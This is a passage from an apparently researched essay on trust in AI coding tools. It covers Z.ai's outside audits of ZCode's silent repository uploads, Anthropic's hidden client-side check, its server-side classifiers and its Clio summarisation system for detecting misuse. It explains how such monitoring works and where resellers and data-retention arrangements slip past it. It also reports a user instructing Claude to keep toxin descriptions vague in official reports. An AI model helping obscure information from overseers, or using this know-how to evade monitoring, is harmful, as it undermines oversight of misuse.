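An outside auditor can examine the company's servers, which users never see. Z.ai is a recent test of how much such audits achieve. In a statement on 18 September, it promised to publish ZCode's code, invite outside assessors and keep reporting on their progress. Three days later, it promised monthly reports on the code's security and rewards for people who report flaws, according to 钛媒体's *智谱回应数据隐私争议*.

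| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the source code | Done on 21 September, without the development history |
| Remove the uploads | Done in version 3.14.0, and confirmed by ferstar |
| Invite outside assessors | Done, with two organisations |
| Publish the full assessment | No published report has come to light |
| Publish monthly security reports | No published report has come to light |
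| Offer a version of its model service that keeps no customer data | In preparation in September |

The last item comes from Li (2026), in *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap*, and concerns the platform customers use to access Z.ai's models, not ZCode specifically. At least two monthly reports should have appeared by now. Z.ai may have published them without attracting attention, but reports that customers can't easily find do little to reassure them.

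The two assessors were the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, and the security company NSFOCUS. The academy found that the storage area used for the uploads contained no data, and NSFOCUS found that Z.ai had deleted the area. Z.ai also told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that NSFOCUS had found no remaining function in the client that could package a repository or send files out.

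These checks are useful evidence about ZCode after the repair, but they can't show what happened before it. 吕 points out that an empty storage area doesn't show who had access to the earlier uploads, where else the data went, or whether anyone decrypted it. Z.ai's server accepted at least one upload, a snapshot of a small public repository of 538 files that ferstar used as a test. To answer 吕's questions, the assessors would need access records from before the deletion, and Z.ai hasn't said whether they saw any.

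Taiyuan Chengming Technology, a company that used ZCode, wrote to Z.ai demanding a list of what it had uploaded, proof of deletion, and an answer on whether the data had left China. Neither side has disclosed the outcome.

Z.ai chose the assessors, and most of what the public knows so far about their findings comes from Z.ai itself. This is weaker oversight than the audits New Jersey imposed on ESEA as part of a legal settlement. But Z.ai has gone further than Anthropic, which has announced no outside review of the hidden check. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could establish how many requests carried a mark and what happened to the accounts that sent them, without publishing anything that would help a reseller.

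### Three bits or the whole conversation

Defenders of client-side checks can argue that the alternatives are worse for privacy, because a company that gives up a tiny signal from the device may read more of what users write instead. In Anthropic's simulated session, the client's opening material and the four source files came to about 15,000 tokens. At roughly four characters a token, that is about 480,000 bits, or 160,000 times as much as the check could report in one request.

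Anthropic's reports show how much monitoring can reveal about users' work. In one case, Anthropic knew the hypothesis, experimental design and dosing in a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. In another, it knew that a researcher had told Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin vague in official progress reports. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

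Some of the people whose data Anthropic received had never chosen to use Claude, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly relayed their customers' requests to it. In those requests, Anthropic's investigators came across working passwords, a company's plans for its main AI programme, and footage of a person under surveillance. DeepSeek and Moonshot were responsible for sending this material, but a company that investigates relayed traffic by reading it will inevitably see confidential information about people who aren't its customers.

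Server-side monitoring intrudes on privacy, but the hidden check's three bits came on top of that monitoring and did not replace it. Anthropic already had classifiers running on customers' requests in February, before the first version of Claude Code with the check, and it continued to analyse requests while the check was running.

The size comparison is also misleading. Anthropic's servers receive the conversation whether or not anyone looks for misuse, because the model can't answer without it. The check took something the server didn't otherwise have, from a place where users didn't expect the company to look. Server-side analysis intrudes by making further use of text that users knowingly sent. Which is worse depends heavily on whether a program or a person reads the text, and on how long the company keeps it.

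The defenders could better argue that a small signal can narrow the search. In the invented example of a million gateway users, the company could read only the conversations of the 58,500 users the check flagged and leave the other 94% alone. But the company already has payment, login and timing data, which can also narrow the search. The check would reduce how many conversations the company reads only if it picked out suspects better than those records do, and Anthropic hasn't published figures showing whether it does.

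Anthropic has also built a system that limits how much its staff read. Clio, which it described in December 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. It then groups similar summaries and uses a model to describe each group. Clio drops groups with too few users, so analysts normally see descriptions of common activities instead of anyone's messages. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

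Clio has already helped to find a coordinated network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although the individual conversations didn't look like violations. The method should work fairly well for distillation, which involves very large numbers of similar requests. Resale is harder to detect this way, because a reseller's customers may be doing all sorts of ordinary programming.

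Clio protects privacy less when Anthropic uses it for enforcement. Anthropic has to identify accounts before it can ban them, so a few authorised staff can trace a suspicious group of conversations back to the accounts involved. A model also has to process every conversation, and some users will object to that even if no person reads the result. Outsiders can study the published method, but they can't check which conversations Anthropic runs through it or how often its staff trace accounts.

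A company can analyze conversations after the fact only if it keeps them for a while. Some business customers arrange for it to keep none, which protects their code from leaks and from curious employees. Anthropic reports that researchers linked to hostile states have abused such arrangements to avoid detection, and argues that it needs to retain some data to identify misuse. Server-side monitoring therefore reveals least about the customers with the strongest privacy protection. For them, a company would have to rely more on automatic checks while it processes a request, or on knowing who the customer is before the work begins.
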